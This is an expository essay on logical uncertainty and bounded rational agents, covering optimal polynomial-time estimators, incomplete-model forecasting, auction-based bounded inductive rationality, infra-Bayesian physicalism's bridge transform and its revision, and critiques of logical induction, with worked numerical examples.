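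Suppose a program reads a list stating which numbers belong to a set, and must estimate the chance that the lottery's winning number is in the set. If the list begins "1 is in, 2 is in, 3 is in" and continues this way, the program must still answer after some finite number of entries, say a million. The set might contain every number, in which case the right answer is 1, or only the first million, in which case it is 0. With an ordinary distribution, in which the first million numbers carry nearly all the probability, those entries would be enough for a good estimate.

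By the same standard, the argument about program D implies that no real agent is obliged to have coherent probabilities for every statement of arithmetic, because no computable agent can have them. But the standard assumes more computing time than someone in Savage's position has. A computer with unlimited time can calculate any digit of π, so the result gives no reason to excuse an agent that hasn't done so.

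### The best estimate a fast program can make

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, considers time limits directly. Her opening example is a bet on whether a passing car's number plate, 7614829, is prime. A friend who is only guessing says it isn't and offers odds of 10 to 1. About 6 percent of numbers near this size are prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, raising it to about 22 percent. At that probability, a $1 bet that the number is prime has an expected profit of $1.42. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses, but it was a good bet for someone who had to decide in a few seconds.

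The 22 percent is reasonable because of how often such quick estimates are right across many numbers. Kosoy therefore assigns probabilities to a whole family of questions. For each size k, a probability distribution determines which question x comes up, and f(x) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator is a program that reads x and returns a number. It has to run in time polynomial in k. An estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

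E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k, and the error ε(k) is negligible. This means that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², or one over any other power of k. Squared error is a suitable measure because a forecaster minimises it, on average, by reporting the true probability.

A small example shows how this produces probabilities. An estimator must give the probability that a number drawn at random from 10 to 99 is prime. Instead of having a time limit, it may look only at the last digit, as if Good's stooge were hiding the first. Nine numbers share each last digit. Five of the nine are prime when that digit is 1, 7 or 9, six are prime when it is 3, and none are prime otherwise. The table compares four estimators.

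| Estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.233 |
| Always 21/90, the overall share of primes | 0.179 |
| 1 if the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, otherwise 0 | 0.167 |
| The share of primes with that last digit | 0.096 |

The last estimator is the best one that uses only the last digit. It gives 5/9 for both 71, which is prime, and 91, which is not. In the full definition, the estimator can read the whole question, and only its limited running time prevents it from finding the answer.

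For some problems, the best estimate is always 1/2. Suppose f is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and no two inputs give the same output. Let x and y be random strings of k bits. The estimator receives y and f(x), but not x, and must estimate the probability that x has an odd number of ones in the positions where y has a one. For example, if x = 1011 and y = 0110, y has ones in the second and third positions, and x has a one in only the third, so the number is odd. The value f(x) determines x and therefore the answer, but no fast program can predict the answer noticeably better than a coin toss.

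Always answering 1/2 gives a squared error of 1/4. If another program's estimates had a squared error of 0.21, their average distance from the right answer would be at most √0.21, or about 0.46. Answering yes with the estimated probability would then be right at least 54 percent of the time. Since no fast program can maintain any such advantage as k grows, the constant 1/2 is optimal. This result depends on the existence of one-way functions, which most cryptographers assume but nobody has proved.

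Kosoy proves that optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are well calibrated. Estimates for two mutually exclusive answers add up to an estimate that one or the other is true. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate for A among the cases where B holds. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average.

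If fast programs can't rule B out, the conditional estimate for A given B is almost unique on average, even for questions where B is false. This gives a limited meaning to some counterpossibles, but not to those about a program whose output is easy to find.

The known weakness is that an optimal estimator may not exist. Kosoy proves that one does exist in two cases, both with a looser error tolerance than the negligible one above. In the first, which covers every problem, the estimator receives a short hint for each size, which can be the text of the best short program for that size. Finding these hints may be extremely slow or impossible. The second case covers problems for which a program can efficiently generate questions along with unbiased estimates of their answers. For example, the program can multiply two random primes, and the question is whether the smaller one ends in 3. The estimator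 generates a batch of such questions, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error.

Savage's digits are a problem for this definition if there is only one question of each size. Suppose question k asks whether the 2^k-th binary digit of π is 1. For every k, either the estimator that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 has no error. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as both, so it has to be almost certain of the right digit for every large k. If no fast program can do this, no optimal estimator exists without hints, and a hint could simply state the digit. The constant 1/2 is a reasonable candidate only if the question for size k is about a digit chosen at random from a large range.

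### A market for incomplete hypotheses

Markets handle a single fixed sequence better, because they compare a trader's gains over many days. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the market from logical induction to hypotheses that describe only part of what will happen. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. For example, a model might require the second bit of every pair to repeat the first, but place no constraint on the first bits.

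Suppose that, under some model, the two bits of each pair always match. The first bit is 1, but the forecaster gives a probability of only 0.8 that the second will also be 1. A gambler who trusts the model buys a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the second bit is 1. If the model is true, the gambler gains 20 cents. When the first bit is unknown, the model gives no reason to bet on either 0 or 1, but the gambler can still bet that the two bits will match. Kosoy shows how to construct suitable gamblers for every model on a countable list.

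As in logical induction, the forecaster sets its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group cannot make a net profit, which limits what each of them can win. If the forecaster kept undervaluing matching pairs, the gambler's winnings would grow without limit, so the forecasts must eventually agree with the model. Kosoy proves that this happens with probability 1 for every model on the list that the true distribution satisfies. The forecaster can learn several incomplete models at once, even if no model on the list describes the whole sequence.

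The models can also include inequalities. If each observation is 0, 1 or 2, a model can include the constraint that each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. This constraint holds for any process seen through a sensor that replaces the true reading with a random one 30 percent of the time.

The observations could also be the outputs of programs, with one bit of each pair from a slow program and the other from a fast replacement. But the forecaster announces a single distribution each day. It learns that the two outputs match, then assigns definite probabilities to everything the models leave open. It doesn't use the sets to choose actions by their worst case, as an infra-Bayesian agent does.

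The guarantee also sets no time by which it must be met, and it covers a future period whose length someone must choose in advance, whereas a Bayesian who has learned a complete model can rely on that model indefinitely. Kosoy leaves computing time out of the analysis, except to note that a forecaster must be more complex than every complete model it considers.

### Bidding to make a decision

An agent that has good probabilities for mathematical statements still has to choose actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, skip the probabilities and define rationality for a sequence of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

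- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have a reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total reward in these tests must fall short of the total promised by an ever-growing amount.

Suppose one option pays $1 if a new remote binary digit of π is 1, and nothing otherwise. The other option is a sure payment that alternates between $0.30 and $0.60. If nobody can predict the digits, always betting on them earns $0.50 on average, and always taking the sure payment earns $0.45. The best plan is to bet when the sure payment is $0.30 and take it when it is $0.60, which earns $0.55 on average.

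One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The promise is always met, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises $0.49. Its tests pay $0.50 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise $0.499, $0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent must therefore estimate at least $0.50 in one kind of round and $0.60 in the other. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must earn an average of $0.55, which requires following the best plan in nearly every round. It learns to treat the digits as fair coin tosses without stating a probability.

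Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, up to their wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. A hypothesis that promises $0.90 for the digit loses $0.40 per test on average and soon runs out of money, but its allowance adds up without limit, so it can always afford another test eventually.

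The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the allowances for all hypotheses add up to about 12.3, so the agent overestimates its reward by at most about 0.012 per round on average. This limit falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it considers. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent needs time proportional to g(t)·q(t), where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Except in trivial cases, an agent that covers all hypotheses within the g(t) limit must exceed that limit itself.

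The theory also doesn't require an agent to compare an option with what would have happened under another. Suppose an agent can take $0.50, or choose a second option that pays $1 if the agent's own program takes the $0.50 on this problem, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that knows it will take the $0.50 also knows that the second option pays $1, so it should choose that instead, which contradicts what it knew. In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, only the option the agent chooses has a reward. The second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it, so the agent learns to take the $0.50 almost every time. It also learns to choose the higher-paying option in Newcomb's problem. An infra-Bayesian physicalist, however, must compare its options with what would have happened under the others.

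The agent has to face similar decisions repeatedly, and the criterion doesn't restrict its choices in any finite number of rounds. The agent considers only the reward for the current round, so it would take $0.60 now even if this ruined every later decision. When two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray, they can learn to cooperate. They can also settle on other patterns of play, as long as neither earns less than it could guarantee on its own.

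The agent's estimates for related statements also need not be consistent with each other. If the agent never faces a decision about whether P and Q agree, it has no reason to learn whether they do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

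## One probability or a set of them?

A logical inductor assigns each statement one probability, and an optimal estimator answers each question with one number. Kosoy and Appel's agent instead uses a set of distributions for at least some programs. When a reader asked whether ordinary probability theory would be enough, Kosoy said no. She argued that an agent needs Knightian uncertainty about a program's output before it can meaningfully ask whether the physical world runs that program, and about its own future actions before it can meaningfully compare them. Small calculations are enough to test both claims.

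### The bridge transform

A physicalist hypothesis is a belief about pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, a set α of computational universes that the physical state does not rule out. Suppose a program P outputs yes or no and a reliable screen shows its output. If the screen shows yes, α contains only universes in which P outputs yes, and P is a realised computation. If nothing in the world depends on P, α can contain universes with either output, and the world need not be running P.

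Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1 makes this precise. Let Θ be the hypothesis and θ a contribution on triples (γ, α, φ), where γ is a computational universe and φ is a physical state. Then θ belongs to the bridge transform, written Br(Θ), if it meets two conditions:

- It puts weight only on triples in which γ is a member of α.
- Take any function s from Γ to Γ, replace γ with s(γ) in every triple, delete the weight on triples where s(γ) is not in α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

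In symbols, the conditions are

supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ, and pr(χ·s⁎θ) ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ.

Here elΓ is the set of pairs (γ, α) with γ in α. The map s⁎ moves the weight from γ to s(γ), χ deletes any weight that lands outside α, and pr drops α from the triple.

The second condition tests whether α is too large. If α leaves both outputs of P open, switching P's output without changing the physical state must give a pair of output and state that the hypothesis already allows. With a reliable screen, the switch would pair the output "no" with a screen that shows "yes". The hypothesis excludes that pair, so α cannot leave both outputs open.

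Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mostly by its mathematical properties. For example, ignoring α in the result gives back exactly the original hypothesis, so the transform never changes what the agent believes about programs and physics. Applying the transform again, with α as the physical state, reveals no further facts about programs.

### When the physical evidence overlaps

Many programs leave little physical evidence of their output. Suppose a program P outputs 0 or 1, the agent is totally ignorant about which, and the output affects only the probability that a lamp is on.

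| | Lamp on | Lamp off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If P outputs 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| If P outputs 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here it is 0.5, because the lamp is on with probability 0.8 in one case and 0.3 in the other. Proposition 2.6 applies to any program P with two possible outputs when the agent is totally ignorant about which one P gives. The highest probability the bridge transform then allows for "the world does not run P" is 1 minus this distance. For the lamp, that is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the total of the bottom row.

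The proof in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* has two halves, and the lamp example illustrates both. To show that 0.5 is possible, we start with the case where P outputs 0. We assign weight 0.3 to the lamp being on with both outputs open, 0.2 to the lamp being off with both outputs open, and 0.5 to the lamp being on with only output 0 open. Changing the output to 1 deletes the last part, and what remains fits within the row for output 1.

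More is impossible. Changing every output to 1 makes all the "not run" weight with the lamp on count towards output 1, which allows at most 0.3. Likewise, changing every output to 0 limits the "not run" weight with the lamp off to 0.2.

If the two rows were identical, the probability that the world does not run P could be as high as 1. If the rows had no overlap, the agent would be certain that the world runs P.

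However, the number 0.5 doesn't require a set of distributions. In Proposition 2.5, Kosoy and Appel split the two rows into a shared part and parts that differ, and show that the shared part can be at most 1 minus the total variation distance. This calculation uses no belief about how likely each output is, so a Bayesian who stored the two rows separately, as a causal model does, could also arrive at 0.5. Total ignorance about the output lets Kosoy and Appel keep both rows in a single belief without scaling either down. If the agent instead gave output 0 a probability of 0.9, its joint belief would contain the first row multiplied by 0.9 and the second by 0.1.

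### What a definite probability does

In a simple case, Definition 1.1 determines what happens when the agent's belief lies between total ignorance and a definite probability, though Kosoy and Appel do not work this out. Suppose Φ has only one physical state, so nothing in the world can depend on P. The agent believes that P outputs 0 with a probability between l and u. Let b be the weight on "not run", and let a₀ and a₁ be the weights on "run" with output 0 and output 1.

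If every output changes to 0, the weight on "run" with output 1 disappears and the rest lands on output 0. The hypothesis allows at most u there, so a₀ + b ≤ u. Changing every output to 1 gives a₁ + b ≤ 1 − l. Adding the two gives

a₀ + a₁ + 2b ≤ 1 + u − l.

In a full distribution, a₀ + a₁ + b = 1, so b is at most u − l. The bridge transform also contains contributions with total weight less than 1. If a₀ and a₁ are both zero, b can be as large as the smaller of u and 1 − l. Checking the other choices of s shows that both limits can be reached.

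| Probability that P outputs 0 | Most weight on "not run" in a full distribution | Most weight on "not run" in any contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing in this world depends on P, so the agent should be able to consider it entirely possible that the world does not run P. Only total ignorance allows this, because with any definite probability, every full distribution in the bridge transform has the world running P.

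The same is true for any number of programs and physical states. If the hypothesis is a single distribution, it fixes the weight on every pair of a computational universe and a physical state. If some of that weight left a second computational universe open, it could move there and give that universe more weight than the hypothesis allows.

Kosoy's summary is that with ordinary distributions, more or less all programs are always running. The words "more or less" are needed because of the last column, and this qualification can affect decisions. Suppose an agent loses $100 if the world does not run P, and can pay $40 to run P on a computer with a reliable screen. If it is totally ignorant of P's output, not paying has a worst expected loss of $100, so it pays. If it thinks P outputs 0 with probability exactly 0.7, not paying has a worst expected loss of only $30, so it keeps its money, as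 though the world were probably running P already.

The exception shrinks as the list of programs grows. With ten yes-or-no programs, equal weights on all 1,024 computational universes, and one physical state, a contribution can put a weight of at most 1/1,024 on "the world runs none of them."

These results support Kosoy's first claim, but only for agents that detect running programs with the bridge transform. A theory that kept the rows of the lamp table separate from the agent's probabilities could use definite probabilities, but it would need another way to represent hypotheses in which the connection between programs and physics is partly unknown.

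### An agent that predicts its own choice

Definite probabilities cause a different problem when the program is the agent's own code, as in the earlier choice between losing $20 and losing $50. Suppose an agent can go left, for a loss of 0.5, or right, for a loss of 1, and believes that it will go left with probability 0.9. Without rescaling, the expected losses are:

- left: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- right: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

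The agent goes right, which is worse. An agent of this kind also cannot be both certain and correct about its own choice. If it assigns probability p to going left, its loss is 0.5p for going left and 1 − p for going right, so it goes left only when p is below 2/3. If it is certain that it will go left, going right has a loss of zero, so it goes right, and if it is certain that it will go right, it goes left.

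Kosoy and Appel use the name Nirvana for the perfect outcome that results from missing weight. In longer problems, most policies come close to Nirvana. An agent that makes twenty choices between two options has 2^20, or about a million, possible sequences of choices. If it spreads a total weight of 1 over them, most must have almost no weight, and therefore almost no loss.

Only total ignorance, the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1, gives both actions their true losses of 0.5 for left and 1 for right. A narrower range can also lead the agent to go left, which is the better choice. If the agent thinks it will go left with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the losses are 0.35 and 0.7. But with a range from 0.8 to 1, the losses are 0.5 and 0.2, so the agent still goes right.

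An ordinary Bayesian would instead rescale, dividing 0.45 by 0.9 and 0.1 by 0.1 to get 0.5 and 1, without using a set of distributions. The problem therefore comes from combining definite probabilities with a rule that does not rescale.

Rescaling has two problems of its own, though. An agent that has worked out that it will go left gives going right a probability of zero, so supposing that it goes right would mean dividing by zero. Rescaling also turns the agent's choice into evidence about the world. If one hypothesis makes it more likely that the agent goes left, that hypothesis gains weight whenever the agent supposes that it goes left. An agent that is totally ignorant of its own choice under every hypothesis avoids both problems.

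### Where one number is enough

The agent can still assign definite probabilities to programs unrelated to its own code. Kosoy and Appel show this with a Turing law, which they define while checking that their theory agrees with conventional models. A Turing law describes a conventional agent that has a fixed boundary with its environment and a computer to run programs on. It separates the programs that compute the agent's actions from all the others. In the simplest kind of Turing law, the agent has an ordinary probability distribution over the outputs of the other programs, and this distribution does not depend on its policy.

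Kosoy and Appel translate such a model into a physicalist hypothesis by keeping that distribution and adding total ignorance about the agent's policy. Suppose the agent thinks P outputs yes with probability 0.7. It can bet on either output, losing $100 if it is wrong, or pay $48 to stay out. When the agent supposes that it bets on yes, all of the probability weight remains, with 0.7 on P outputting yes and 0.3 on no. The expected loss is $30, compared with $70 for betting on no and $48 for staying out, so the agent bets on yes, as a Bayesian would.

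Kosoy and Appel prove that this agreement holds for every policy if the loss depends only on the agent's own actions and observations, and if the model predicts that the computer's answers match the programs' outputs. More general Turing laws allow sets of distributions for the other programs too, but do not require them.

The separation rules out some situations that physicalism was meant to handle. For example, Kosoy and Appel think an agent that runs a simulation of itself on its computer should expect to experience that simulation, but the conventional model does not include this possibility.

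The result also leaves largely open which of the other programs the world runs. For those, Kosoy and Appel prove only that the bridge transform lies somewhere between "the world settles every output" and "the world settles none". The difference matters to an agent that would pay $40 to have P run, but not to one that cares only about its own experiences. How much Knightian uncertainty an agent needs therefore depends partly on what it cares about, though it always needs some about its own actions.

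### Ogren's revised definitions

All the limits calculated so far are upper limits on the probability of "not run". The bridge transform sets no upper limit on the probability of "run", so the agent must allow for the possibility that the world runs P, even if the lamp would behave the same whatever P outputs.

Kosoy explained to Filan that an agent may describe the world in terms of people and tennis balls, and later find a more detailed description in terms of quantum fields. Programs that the current description misses might be running at a still finer level. The agent can never rule this out, so under the worst-case rule it gains nothing by wishing that a program were not running.

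*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this restriction. Ogren calls the 2021 version the liberal bridge transform and defines a conservative one. The conservative version starts with the contributions in which no more weight can move to a larger α, then adds only what is needed to make the result a valid belief. Under total ignorance with a single physical state, the liberal version allows both "run" and "not run", while the conservative version gives only "not run". Under the conservative version, an agent can therefore be certain that a program is not running and can prefer that it stay that way.

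Ogren points out that learning a program's output can add a possibility the agent had excluded, although learning is supposed to narrow the possibilities. Suppose an agent starts in total ignorance about a program P, so the conservative transform makes it certain that the world does not run P. If it then learns that P outputs 0, the world runs P in every contribution it keeps.

Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021. They saw it as an easy way to escape the restriction and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren, who credits Kosoy with all the mathematics in the revision, describes the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining hole. Nobody has yet shown whether the change damages learning.

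The revision also changes the status of the argument for sets. Ogren defines a computationalist hypothesis directly, as a belief about which outputs are correct and which ones the physical world settles. The hypothesis must be coherent, meaning that if it allows some weight on a computational universe γ while α leaves others open, it must also allow that weight to move to any of the others.

Suppose an agent believes that the world does not settle P's output, but that P outputs yes with probability 0.9. The coherence condition lets all the weight move to yes, or all of it to no, so the agent must be totally ignorant about P. A definite probability for an unsettled output is therefore impossible by definition. Kosoy and Appel proved in 2021 that the results of the bridge transform have this property. Making it a definition gives the theory a cleaner foundation but does not provide a new reason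 to accept it.

People often hold beliefs that the condition forbids. Someone who sees a seven-digit number can think it has about a 6 percent chance of being prime, even if nobody has tested it. Ogren partly answers this by letting an agent know something about a program's output without the world running the whole program. If P prints a digit, the world might settle that the digit is even, leaving 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 open. The agent can also assign probability 0.9 to the world settling that the digit is even and 0.1 to it settling that the digit is odd. But this partial knowledge can only rule out outputs. It never makes one remaining output more likely than another, so once the digit is settled as even, the agent can't favour 4 over 6.

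Ogren sees an ethical use for this kind of knowledge. An agent might want to predict how a simulated person would react to something painful without causing the pain. It could use rough rules to narrow down the possible reactions, and avoid the detailed simulation that would determine the exact one.

### Is it a matter of fact which programs run?

In the table for one physical state, an agent that is certain of P's output must conclude that the world runs P, although nothing in that world depends on P. The same is true of any fact that is certain under a hypothesis. By Proposition 2.7, α can contain only computational universes that the hypothesis allows for the given physical state. If the hypothesis includes only universes in which P outputs 0, every physical state counts as settling that P outputs 0.

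Kosoy and Appel themselves raise the resulting objection that a hypothesis seems to be one agent's subjective knowledge, even though the theory was supposed to describe the world without giving any observer a special place. Two agents could watch the same world and disagree about whether it runs P because only one of them knows P's output.

They reply that the agent's knowledge is also part of the world. If an agent has learned that P outputs 0, its memory now contains that fact, so the physical world does settle what P outputs. A second agent that understands how the first one reasons would have to agree. Ogren's examples are equally broad about what counts as running a computation. In them, the world computes 7 × 9 when somebody types it into a working calculator, works it out in their head, or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

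This reply works best for facts that an agent has learned in the history it is considering. A hypothesis can also include histories in which nobody builds the agent. If its designers have removed every computational universe in which P outputs 1, those histories also count as settling P's output, even though no memory in them contains the answer. An agent can ignore such histories if it cares only about its own experiences, but not if it cares about other programs.

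A related worry concerns agents that want the world to run a particular program. Suppose a program P simulates a person's happy life and then outputs "yes". An agent that proves P outputs "yes", without simulating anything, would count P as realised and have no further reason to run it. The designers could avoid this by having the agent care about programs that output the details of the life, such as what the person thinks at each moment, because a short proof that P outputs "yes" would settle very few of those details.

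Kosoy hopes for a theorem showing that agents can agree on which programs run. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge between them. Kosoy told Filan that this theorem does not apply to conventional agents, because each has a prior defined from its own point of view. An AI system and its user could therefore share all their evidence and still disagree, for example about whether they live in a simulation. Physicalist agents describe everything in terms of the same programs, so she conjectures that a version of Aumann's result holds for them. Neither she nor Appel had proved such a version when she spoke to Filan, and the 2021 article lists the question among those with no clear way to approach them.

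### The price of caution

Using a set of distributions can also cost an agent money. Suppose a ticket costs 8 cents and pays $1 if a distant digit of π is 7. If one in ten such digits is a 7, the ticket is worth 10 cents on average. The agent can buy a ticket, sell one for the same price, or do nothing.

| Probability that the digit is 7 | Worst expected gain from buying | Worst expected gain from selling | Choice |
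|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −8 cents | −92 cents | Do nothing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | −3 cents | −7 cents | Do nothing |
| 0.09 to 0.11 | +1 cent | −3 cents | Buy |

An agent that gives the digit a probability of exactly 0.10 expects to gain 2 cents per ticket, or $20 on a thousand tickets. The agents in the first two rows give up this gain. They have good reason to do so if the digits might follow a pattern that makes them lose money, but the evidence for such a pattern may be very weak.

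One reply is that a cautious agent should consider several hypotheses, some more informative than others. Suppose it gives half its prior to total ignorance about the digits and half to the hypothesis that each new digit has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 of being 7, whatever the earlier digits were. If only one ticket is on offer, buying it loses 3.5 cents when averaged over the two hypotheses' worst cases, so the agent doesn't buy it.

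Now suppose the agent can buy 100,000 tickets, one after another, and plans to buy them all unless the next purchase could push its net loss past $20. Under total ignorance, the worst result is a loss of $20. Under the informative hypothesis, the chance of ever reaching that limit is below 1 percent, so the worst expected gain is at least $990. The average of these two values is a gain of at least $485, so the agent starts buying.

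The plan requires many similar bets and a prior that includes the informative hypothesis. It also gives up some of the protection that sets were supposed to provide. Like any single named program, a range such as 0.09 to 0.11 leaves out the accurate probability, so an agent using it trusts that the digits it bets on contain no pattern that hurts it. A logical inductor's price of 10 cents depends on much the same assumption, that the digits are pseudorandom.

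The worst-case rule also affects how much an agent bets. When gains and losses are proportional to the stake, the worst expected gain is too. An agent with a single set of distributions therefore stakes either as much as it can or nothing, and can't act on a slight suspicion by making a small bet.

Some beliefs in the wider infra-Bayesian theory do recommend small bets. Suppose a bettor has 50 cents and can bet x cents at even odds that a program outputs 1. Murphy chooses the output, and if he chooses 0, the bettor's remaining money counts three times. The bettor then maximises the smaller of 3 × (50 − x) and 50 + x by betting 25 cents, which makes the two equal. It is much less clear what fact about the program the factor of three would represent.

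### Prices with a spread

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens. Someone who will buy it for up to 5 cents and sell it for 15 cents or more acts as though the event's probability were between 0.05 and 0.15. The statistician Peter Walley built a theory of probability on this connection between ranges and betting prices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* explains, a range in Walley's account is an incomplete description of a person's confidence, not the confidence itself. Even if 0.8 to 0.9 is the tightest range that fits, it leaves several possibilities open. For Kosoy and Appel's agent, the set and the prior over hypotheses leave nothing further to describe, because the agent's decisions depend only on them.

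Demski has suggested that the same connection might unite infra-Bayesianism with logical induction. The market would have a spread for each statement instead of a single price, so traders would buy at a higher price than they could sell for. Kosoy's earlier market for incomplete hypotheses has no spread, because its forecaster announces a single distribution each day.

Suppose such a market lets traders buy the ticket on a digit of π for 11 cents and sell it for 9. If one in ten digits is a 7, and traders can find no pattern in the digits, traders lose an average of one cent per ticket whether they buy or sell. If the prices were 14 cents to buy and 12 to sell, a trader could gain an average of 2 cents per ticket by selling. The market can therefore use traders' profits to learn where the spread should be, just as a logical inductor uses them to learn its prices.

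A market can avoid exploitation without narrowing its spread. If it sells every $1 ticket for $1 and buys it back for nothing, it can never lose money to anyone. It would meet a criterion based only on exploitation without learning anything, much as an agent in permanent total ignorance never relies on a false probability. A criterion for markets with spreads would therefore need a further condition that favors narrow spreads. Demski thought that combining the two approaches in one theory would be difficult but probably possible, and did not propose such a condition.

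## Which guarantee should a theory of logical uncertainty give?

A market can resist exploitation without learning anything. Kosoy prefers to judge an agent by how well it achieves its goals. She measures this by regret, the difference between what the agent achieves and what the best policy for the true hypothesis would achieve.

Suppose an agent bets on program outputs once a day and can lose up to $100 each time. If its total regret after T days is at most 100√T dollars, its average shortfall is at most $10 a day over the first 100 days and at most $1 a day over the first 10,000. A logical inductor's guarantee gives no such limit on the average shortfall after a given number of days.

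*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives several reasons for wanting regret bounds. A Bayesian agent does well on average over the worlds its prior covers, but it lives in only one world, and a regret bound applies to each hypothesis separately. Kosoy also notes that natural selection favoured people who could gather berries and escape from lions, yet their descendants design rockets, which hints that human learning has some guarantee that isn't tied to one environment.

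### Kosoy's four criticisms of logical induction

Kosoy thinks logical induction might be useful inside a metacognitive agent. Her first criticism is that its guarantee concerns only beliefs, while an agent needs one about its success in the outside world. The theorems that Garrabrant and colleagues prove are indeed about prices, which represent beliefs. One can add a decision rule in which the market estimates the agent's utility conditional on each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. But suppose the market estimates that an action would pay 40 cents when it would pay 90. If the agent never takes that action, bets on what it would have paid never settle, so no trader can profit by correcting the estimate.

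Oesterheld and colleagues show that a similar criterion can apply to actions. Their agent has to test any hypothesis whose predicted reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, so it can't neglect the better action forever. This answers the criticism for repeated decisions, but only in the limit and only for the reward in the current round.

The second criticism is that logical induction has no useful rates of convergence and learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which Kosoy says is "bound to be astronomically inefficient". Suppose the deductive process uses an alphabet of 50 symbols and checks all texts in order of length. Before it reaches a 100-character proof, it has to check about 10^168 99-character texts. An agent that wants to know what a program P outputs could instead run P, which might take a second.

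No algorithm could supply a rate for every theorem, so it would be fair to ask for rates only on some limited class of statements. Regret bounds need similar limits, as Kosoy's password game shows. An agent enters n binary digits, then receives a reward if they match the password and has to start again if they don't. The game takes only about n bits to describe, and the agent can get from any position to any other in about n steps. But with 40 digits, the agent needs about half a trillion attempts on average to find the password. So even in a world without permanent mistakes, a general regret bound can't grow only modestly with the length of the true hypothesis and the distance between states.

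The fixed sequence of theorems is easier to change. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of logical induction, states that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. The algorithm sets each day's prices using only the theorems published so far. The deductive process could therefore use the previous day's prices to select a program, run it, and publish its output. The market would still be a logical inductor, but its guarantee would be the same whether or not the selected programs were useful.

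Third, Kosoy says that logical induction in its present form ignores how much computation it requires. The criterion limits the traders' running time but not the market's. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* raises the related complaint that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no effective estimates of how much computation it needs. The theorems describe what a logical inductor eventually learns, so they can't show that a reasoner with one hour of computing time has done as well as possible.

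Oesterheld and colleagues partly answer this criticism with an agent that takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it considers. They also argue that no theory can determine the best way to spend ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem, or the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

The fourth criticism, that a logical inductor doesn't use what it has learned to improve its own learning, is only partly right. Suppose a fast program B is good at predicting what other programs output. A trader can follow B's predictions, and if they are better than the market's prices, its trades push the prices toward them. The market can therefore adopt a better forecasting method. But the procedure that computes the prices never improves, because it keeps simulating every trader on its list and searching for prices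 by brute force. A metacognitive agent could consult B and skip most of that work, but Kosoy says only that it can "arguably" improve its own learning algorithm in this way, and she has not proved it.

### Demski's case for a wider class of updates

A Bayesian agent revises its beliefs by conditioning on evidence. The general infra-Bayesian rule also carries forward the value the agent expected in the cases the evidence rules out, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. Demski argues that rationality requires neither rule. Under what the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called radical probabilism, a person's present and future beliefs only have to be consistent with each other. In particular, today's probability must equal the person's expectation of tomorrow's.

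If somebody prices a ticket at 30 cents today but is sure they will price it at 60 cents tomorrow, a trader can buy it today and sell it back tomorrow for a certain gain of 30 cents. A change of belief that gives traders no such opportunity can be rational, even if the person can't name any evidence for it.

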